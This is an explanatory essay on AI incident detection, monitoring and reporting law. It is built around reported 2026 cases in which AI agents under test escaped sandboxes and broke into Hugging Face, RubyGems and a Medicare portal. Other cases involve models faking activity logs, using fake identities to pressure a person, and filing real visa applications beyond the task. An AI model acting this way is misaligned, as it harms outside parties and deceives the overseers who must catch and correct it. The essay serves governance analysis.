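# Why the institutions that detect AI failures are under-built until after a costly incident

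## What detection infrastructure is, and what under-built means

Detection infrastructure means standing arrangements for finding failures in a technology and reporting them to people who can act on them. Aviation has accident investigators, and medicine has registers of side effects. Artificial intelligence has equivalents, but most are young, and they mainly concern frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

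One explanation for under-built detection is that companies and governments pay for it late, because its value is mainly visible when something breaks. AI had a costly incident in July 2026, when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Judging whether there was too little detection before then, and whether that is a general pattern, requires some definitions and simple arithmetic.

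An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In October 2026, the US government's standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) adopted a similar pair of terms in their voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for the most advanced AI.) The agencies count an agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the company feels any effect. A precursor is an earlier, smaller event of the same kind as a later serious one, so unlike a near miss, it can be recognised only in hindsight.

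### The five parts

Most detection begins inside the company, because the company holds the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of internal monitoring. Fast classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs as they occur, slower ones re-examine whatever the first layer flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs pick up failures that the real-time filters missed. In 2026, Anthropic carried out a log review that no outsider could have run. It searched 481 million transcripts in two stages, flagging 9.2 million for closer review, to find four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

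However, logs are of little use if nobody reads them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments involved, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Automated monitors also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers faults in running services and may not apply to misbehaving agents, but it is a reason to have more than one way of detecting failures.

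A third-party audit is an examination of a company's systems or practices by an independent body. It is especially useful for checking the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who have only public information can rarely tell under what conditions a company ran a safety evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. They propose that auditors get deep access to non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use and how managers make safety decisions.

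Outside examination of AI mostly consists of testing a single model. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Anthropic's Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a simulated computer network. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's later review, recounts that the model went further and created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. A test like that can expose behaviour that ordinary use would not provoke, but it reveals much less about how the company is run. Even a full audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

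Incident and near-miss reporting passes a finding from the people who have it to people who do not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Officials can dismiss one such event as a fluke, but by comparing many reports they could see which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm.

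Near misses matter because they should be more common than disasters, but definitions differ on whether they count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, so a stray visa application that hurt nobody would probably fall outside it. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, and the Basel II banking rules treat them as an input to risk management, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues found no near-miss system in wide use.

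A report filed in the first days usually records that something happened but explains little about why, which is left to independent investigation. After the July attack, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent only six days working on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned about the agents' conduct between June 26 and July 13. One or two agents were previously thought to have attacked Hugging Face, but the review put the number at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR has since called for investigators to have much broader access, including the ability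 to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

The last part is shared records, which let people compare failures across companies and years. The AI Incident Database holds 6,173 reports, according to its slides. Anyone can submit a report, and human reviewers check them. METR keeps a smaller collection of 44 documented cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But public collections contain only what somebody published or volunteered, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. A developer can gather full data, but only about its own systems.

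None of the five is a good substitute for the others. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, lists how the public had learned of that year's incidents: from independent researchers, the AI firms, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting is not on the list, although several jurisdictions already had it.

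### Detection is not prevention

Prevention makes a failure less likely to start, while detection shortens the time before somebody knows about it. NIST, NSA and CISA separate the two by dividing incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Limiting an agent's network access is part of preparing, monitoring for unexpected activity is part of detecting, and shutting the agent down is part of responding.

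A leak at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 shows how much can depend on the second stage, detection. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Prevention had failed, and the path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company did not know about the leak for almost all of the time the path was open.

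Detection prevents harm only when someone with the authority to intervene does so, or when engineers use the finding to repair a weakness before it causes something worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The monitor had worked, and in hindsight the activity it flagged was a precursor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made the same point about regulation in slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), arguing that a duty to report is no substitute for the capacity to respond.

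### Who pays and who benefits

Three ideas from economics recur in explanations of why detection might be too small.

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but it had to deal with the intrusion.

A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published account of how agents escaped a test environment is close to a pure public good, since every developer can learn from it.

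Free riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing. A developer that studies its rivals' incident reports and publishes none of its own is free riding.

### A test for "under-built"

A fair test of whether there should have been more monitoring compares the expected loss that detection avoids with what detection costs, because in hindsight more monitoring can seem justified after any accident. In an invented example, a monitoring system costs $20m a year and halves the annual chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2.5%. Such a failure would cost society $2bn, including the losses of the developer and everyone else affected.

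Without the system, the expected loss is 5% of $2bn, or $100m a year. With it, the chance of failure falls to 2.5% and the expected loss to $50m. The system saves an expected $50m a year and costs $20m, so it is worth building, with a net gain to society of $30m. Most years would have had no failure even without the system, so the saving is an average over many years and will not show up in any one year's accounts.

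More spending can fail this test. Suppose a second $20m a year would cut the chance from 2.5% to 2%. That would save $10m in expected losses, which is less than it costs, so society should decline. Detection is under-built when it is below the level at which one more dollar spent on it would save society exactly one dollar of expected loss. Above that level it is over-built, even if the risk is frightening.

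The halving also assumes that somebody acts on what the monitor finds. If the saving is proportional to the share of findings that staff act on, a company that acts on two in five saves $20m and only breaks even. The monitor's $20m cost also ought to account for burdens that are easy to leave out. Sidhu and colleagues mention the labour of sorting through large numbers of alerts and the loss of privacy when a company logs what its users type.

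Nobody can estimate these numbers for AI with much confidence. If only the starting chance of failure in the example changes, the system breaks even at 2% a year. At 1% it would save only $10m, less than it costs. It takes a long time to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one from experience, because ten years without a serious failure would have a probability of about 90% in the first case and 60% in the second. Frontier AI does not have ten comparable years to look back on, because the systems change so much from year to year.

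The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Testing before release helps less than one would hope, because models can now more often tell a test from real use. Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and it is not obvious whether 700 agents attacking one company should count as one incident or 700.

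The record of AI failures depends on how hard people have looked for them. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the July attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A short list of past incidents may therefore mean that failures are rare or that detection is poor, and much of the evidence that could settle whether detection is worth its cost has to come from detection itself.

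The claim that these institutions are under-built until after a costly incident is a hypothesis with two parts, that detection beforehand was smaller than the test would justify and that it takes a costly incident to make it grow. Either part could be false on its own. A modest system may have been the right size for what people knew at the time, and an industry may build monitoring without waiting for a catastrophe. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) offers two cases against the second part. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to learn which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated shipping, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test new electrical devices. But those insurers were in the business of paying for wrecks and fires, so the cases are better evidence that monitoring can come before regulation than that it can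 come before losses.

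## What existed for AI before July 2026, and what was built after

By early July 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that required frontier developers to report serious AI incidents, and New York had passed such a law, but it had not yet taken effect. Government institutes and private groups tested models, and public databases recorded AI failures. Any evidence that detection was under-built must therefore come from gaps in these arrangements.

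### The arrangements already in place

The EU's rules came first. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That was about three weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that much of the detail is in the Commission's guidelines and a Code of Practice. Neither document binds companies or courts. But OpenAI has signed the code, and the Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

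California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, it applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500m. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The public sees only an annual aggregate of these reports. LawAI, a legal research group, says nothing in SB 53 lets the office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

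New York's RAISE Act shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours, but only from 1 January 2027, when a similar Illinois law also takes effect. Both laws use essentially California's definition of an incident, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

The remaining arrangements were voluntary. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR tested models that developers gave them access to. There was also no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which proposed one that included near misses.

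| Arrangement | Binding in early July 2026? | Did it cover training and testing? | Did it cover near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines | Uncertain for models not on the EU market | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Internal use in part, safety evaluations no | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not until 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| Government institutes and private evaluators | No | Yes, for models that developers shared | Only those that a test brought out |
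| Public incident databases | No | Seldom; they mainly recorded harm from deployed systems | Mostly no |

In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it. Eight of the state's members of Congress had written to him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, now says it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The veto is fairly good evidence that governments wait for an incident, since California had a more demanding scheme available two years before the breach. But Newsom's stated objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, still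 don't regret opposing the bill.

### What happened between May and September

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious in a series of events in which agents under test or in training reached systems outside their developer's control. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing. OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

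Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to a timeline on Boston 25 News. Those break-ins were months old. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how in one case a model had stolen data and in another it had planted malware. Meta disclosed a breach of another company on 5 August. On 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

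The contractor Irregular had run the tests in these cases. It said Meta's breach involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so some of these apparently separate failures may have been one failure that several companies were slow to notice.

The list of known incidents involving OpenAI's agents also grew. In September, an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and used them to probe Hugging Face's network, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports. In May, other agents had flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and hijacked a dormant German wiki. On 18 June, an agent got into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system. UA.News' *Australia to consider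 mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, says the agent also reached three other systems.

| Incident | When it happened | Delay before somebody found it | Who found it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | From 13 May | About four months | Independent researcher | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems | May | At least seven weeks | Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group | The Straits Times |
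| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | May | At least seven weeks | Outside researchers | The Straits Times |
| Google's model hacks three companies | May | Unknown; public after about four months | Unknown; Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | Boston 25 News |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Months before late July | Months | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Freedman and Hadfield |
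| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Six to eleven weeks | OpenAI | UA.News |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Days | Hugging Face | KQED |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months | Anthropic | Hoefer |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Minutes, by California's account | OpenAI | IBTimes UK |

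Outsiders found four of the eight incidents whose finder is known. Adding three cases with vaguer dates changes the proportion little, to five of eleven. In those three cases, the research lab Transluce found an attempted hack of a US Education Department website, Anthropic found its own incident involving visa applications, and OpenAI found that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites in unexpected ways.

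Roughly half is a high share for outsiders with no access to the companies' logs. Freedman and Hadfield, arguing for a bill to license independent verifiers, wrote in August that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the developers had kept quiet. That claim proved too strong, because researchers later found several incidents from traces left on public sites. However, the share covers only incidents that became public. California says in a lawsuit that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, while telling investigators of more than 80. No court has tested those figures, and not every incident was necessarily a successful attack. If OpenAI found most of the unpublished incidents itself, outsiders' share of the total is much smaller.

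Of the incidents that clearly took place before OpenAI came forward on 21 July, only the Hugging Face breach was discovered within days, and the victim's security team caught it. The developers found most of their own cases weeks or months later, when they had a reason to search old records. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had caught the May probing. That is plausible but far from certain, because the staff on call in late June saw an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report described the theft of one user's credential, which the researchers considered only part of the activity.

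Even after companies found an incident, they could be slow to tell the people affected. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI learned of the Australian breach in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public. Anthropic was quicker, telling Philadelphia's police within weeks of detecting the false tip, but the police complained that the overall delay was about two months.

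The September incident in the last row suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved by then. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which is correct under the law's definitions.

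SB 53 recognises four categories of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. Another covers catastrophes, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no published account suggests damage close to $1bn.

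The remaining category, deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, comes closest to applying, since some of the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the deception has to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. That exclusion makes sense if the aim is to let companies provoke bad behaviour in a test without reporting each instance, but it works badly when the behaviour reaches somebody else's servers.

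SB 53 may not even cover the internal model mainly responsible for the breach. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and there is not enough public data to determine whether this model exceeded that threshold.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That fits a law about catastrophes, but a state that hears only about catastrophes cannot learn from the smaller events that precede them. The law does require large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which might reveal some of those events. LawAI objects that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company that examines its internal models less thoroughly has less to report.

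It proposes making developers report events that anyone can observe, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not harm follows. The duty would fall on the developer, whatever the model's size, and the state could compel records and testimony. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also asked for a stronger law. In August, it called on California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise third parties, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

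### How the breach stood under EU law

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it is debatable whether it had to.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit, and lawyers tend to read "property" in this part of the Act as physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as medical devices, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

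The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines, which treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents and give the example of a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on it. That seems a fair reading, but no court has confirmed it.

Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the attack was not intended for public release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, during the incident. According to LawAI's analysis, Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and a useful report then had to describe the internal model too. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much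 less certain.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. That is more than California could do under SB 53. But OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. The EU's reporting duty therefore produced a report on the most conspicuous incident but missed at least one quieter event from two months earlier, the kind that is most important for a detection system to catch.

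### What governments and companies did next

| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting | Binding on the agencies, with no new duty for developers |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| 9 October | Press reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force wants immediate disclosure of incidents | A demand, with no federal law clearly behind it |
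| October | EU AI Office investigates the Hugging Face breach | Binding law |
| 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish ten practices for training and evaluation | Voluntary |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Binding only if a court grants the state's demands |
| 17 November | New York's Attorney General announces an AI enforcement unit | Official enforcement; the RAISE Act binds from January 2027 |
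| November | Australia accepts 18 recommendations from an urgent review | A government commitment, with no duty for developers yet |

Newsom's order gave the agencies until 16 November to suggest how the state could require reports of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom also asked them how to require outside evaluators, a measure close to one in the bill he had vetoed. Eleven days after the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

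The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force set up in October. According to Hoefer, its first formal meeting put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, the three federal agencies published their practices, which Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) dates to 16 October.

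On paper, these recommended practices fill several of the gaps in SB 53. They apply during training and evaluation, when most of the 2026 incidents began. They include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, sharing information publicly, and giving third parties a way to report incidents to the developer. Such a reporting channel would have helped the outsiders who found OpenAI's agents on their servers.

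NIST, NSA and CISA address near misses more than the reporting laws do. They recommend that developers set criteria and severity scores for near misses in advance and be able to shut an agent down when one occurs. According to Hoefer, the agencies have also created channels for sharing near misses and incidents with the government. No federal rule requires developers to follow the recommendations or use the channels.

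Australia may go further. Its government has agreed to consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within set deadlines, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has said that it will establish an AI safety regulator. The review also proposed that officials consider making it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable measures against harmful actions by their models. None of these measures was in force when the government announced them.

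California argues in its suit that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards created a public nuisance and violated unfair competition law, and it wants a court to order changes in how the company operates. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable" and complained that OpenAI had not given detailed information on dozens of other incidents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The breadth of the other companies' disclosures partly supports that reply, but the reply does not address the charge that OpenAI missed warnings of its own.

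Members of both parties in Congress have proposed mandatory audits and incident reporting. None of the bills had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the emerging rules. Almost five months after the breach, the steps in the table had produced a lot of guidance and two official actions against OpenAI, but no new binding reporting duty for developers.

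### GovAI's seven recommendations

On the day of Newsom's order, GovAI published its brief on how to repair incident reporting. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it.
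5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which reduce or remove penalties for those who report their own failures, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have closed the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed in California. The third addresses a weakness in the inquiry that followed. METR and Redwood's investigators could not look further back than 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A voluntary inquiry on those terms can explain what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew.

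Tracing matters because a reporting duty is worth little if a company does not know that the agents involved are its own. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were responsible only after an outside group found the activity, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

By December, voluntary federal practices covered several of these points, including near misses, testing and the preservation of evidence. A safe harbour is harder to reconcile with events, since California was by then suing the company that had disclosed the most. The EU offers a limited version, because its Code of Practice does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Whether penalties discourage developers from looking for failures is a separate question.

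### How much was already on the way

Some of what arrived after July 2026 had already been scheduled. The EU had long since set the date its power to fine would begin, and New York's law was already due to start in 2027.

The federal work on incident response also began before the July 2026 breach. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to work with industry on how to handle AI incidents, which led NIST to hold a workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. NIST's report on the workshop sets out plans to update its main guide to incident response, revise its advice on keeping logs, and form a standing community for exchanging lessons, but gives no deadlines. The breach may have sped up the part on agents in training and evaluation, which appeared as separate guidance in October, but NIST had already been building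 some of this capacity without a disaster to prompt it.

Other steps are easier to attribute, though not always to incidents alone. Australia's review followed directly from the breach of its portal. Newsom was responding to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but also to wider alarm, which had risen after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone.

### Was the trigger costly, or only visible?

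The direct losses in 2026 seem to have been small, although the hypothesis is that detection grows after a *costly* incident. Published accounts describe access and disruption but give no monetary figure for the harm. The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets whose names and files suggested links to cybersecurity tests. The company reported no effect on its other public models or datasets. Albanese called the privacy consequences of the Australian breach minor, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

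The larger costs probably came afterwards. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and it now faces a lawsuit. But most of these costs came from the reaction, so they can't explain why people reacted.

Visibility seems to explain the record better. The named victim of the Hugging Face breach spoke up within days, and the developer then admitted responsibility and called the event unprecedented. The breach also resembled a danger that researchers had warned about for years, so officials could treat it as a sign of something worse. Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that draws attention this way a focusing event.

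In May, OpenAI's agents were already probing Hugging Face and flooding RubyGems, and Google's model was breaking into three companies, but hardly anyone knew and no government acted. The comparison with July is rough, because the July breach was both more visible and more serious than the May probing. Google's case comes closer to separating visibility from severity, because the public learned of the May break-ins only in September, when a newspaper asked about them.

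## Why the benefits of monitoring go unseen

A company that monitors its systems well has mostly uneventful years, but so does a lucky company that monitors them badly. The people who pay for monitoring therefore learn little about its value from experience. This makes monitoring easy to cut when staff are busy and hard for a politician to take credit for.

### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose a company installs the hypothetical monitoring system described earlier, which cuts the annual chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2.5%. After five years without a serious failure, the company wants to know whether the system works or whether it was just lucky.

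If the system does nothing, the chance of avoiding a failure is 95% in one year and 0.95⁵, or 77%, over five. If the system works, the five-year chance is 0.975⁵, or 88%. The company should therefore expect five years without a failure in either case. The strength of that evidence, called the likelihood ratio, is 88% divided by 77%, or 1.14. After five such years, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the system worked should raise that to 53%.

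Each additional quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.975/0.95, or about 1.026. Evidence of 20 to 1 would raise the same person's confidence from 50% to 95%. The number of quiet years needed is

ln 20 ÷ ln(0.975/0.95) = 2.996 ÷ 0.02598 ≈ 115.

| Quiet years in a row | Probability if the system does nothing | Probability if it works | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
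| 5 | 77% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 115 | 0.3% | 5% | 20 | 95% |

The wait would probably be longer. Even with a working system, the company has a serious failure about once every 40 years, so it has only a 5% chance of going 115 years without one. A failure in any given year is twice as likely if the system is useless, so each failure halves the ratio and cancels the evidence from about 27 quiet years. With these setbacks, a working system would take about 375 years on average to produce 20-to-1 evidence.

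Companies can shorten the wait by pooling their records. Ten similar companies that install the same system accumulate ten company-years every calendar year. They could reach 115 quiet company-years in eleven and a half years, and the 375-year average would fall to about 37. That is still a long time for a technology that changes from year to year. The calculation also assumes that the companies' failures are independent, so ten developers who share a testing contractor, as several did in 2026, provide less evidence than ten who do not.

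Smaller failures are more common, so counting them is another way to learn faster. If monitoring cut the annual chance of some lesser failure from 50% to 25%, eight years without one would be enough for 20-to-1 evidence that it worked. But a new monitor picks up minor failures that nobody used to notice, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. A manager who went by the record would conclude that the monitor had made things worse.

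A company can also stage failures to see how many its monitor catches. This tests the monitor well and takes days instead of decades. But the monitor's value also depends on how often real failures would occur and how much they would cost, which the company can't learn from staged ones.

### How neglect can look like progress

Monitoring competes for staff time with work whose results managers can see within days. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, explain how even able, well-intentioned managers can get this trade-off wrong. They studied process improvement, which includes maintaining machines and finding the causes of defects, through more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, oil, semiconductors and cars. Like monitoring, process improvement takes time away from production now but reduces failures later.

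In their model, output depends on the hours people spend producing and on the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour yields. Staff can spend an hour on production or on improvement. An hour of production adds to output only once, whereas a successful improvement raises the yield of every later hour. But improvements typically take a few months to work in a simple process such as running a machine, and can take several years in product development. Capability also erodes without upkeep, as machines wear and procedures go out of date.

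The trouble starts when output falls short of its target:

1. Managers press for more output. Staff take fewer breaks and work overtime, and output rises.
2. When there are no more spare hours, staff skip maintenance, training and the search for causes. They put the time into production, and output rises further.
3. Capability has not yet fallen, so for a while the neglect seems to cost nothing.
4. Capability then erodes. Each hour yields less, and output drops below the target again.
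5. Managers press harder, which leaves even less time for improvement.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. In their simulations, pushing people to work harder improved performance at first and then worsened it. Spending more time on improvement lowered output at first, but output then settled at a permanently higher level. A manager who compares the two policies by their early results will choose the wrong one.

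Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often draw the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Managers suspect that people are slacking and put pressure on them. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from improvement work. Managers see output rise by six hours' worth but do not see where the hours came from, so they overestimate the slack threefold. This seems to confirm their view that the workers were the problem, and they blame the workers again when capability declines months later.

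Pressure also makes people hide bad news, which is particularly damaging for detection. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first. At another, the motto was never to reveal a problem before having the solution. Companies in the study also tended to promote people who had rescued troubled projects over people who had kept projects out of trouble. The paper's title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

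### What happened at Du Pont and Lima

Repenning and Sterman describe two companies that escaped the trap. In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so more machines broke down, and mechanics had to leave the remaining planned work to make repairs.

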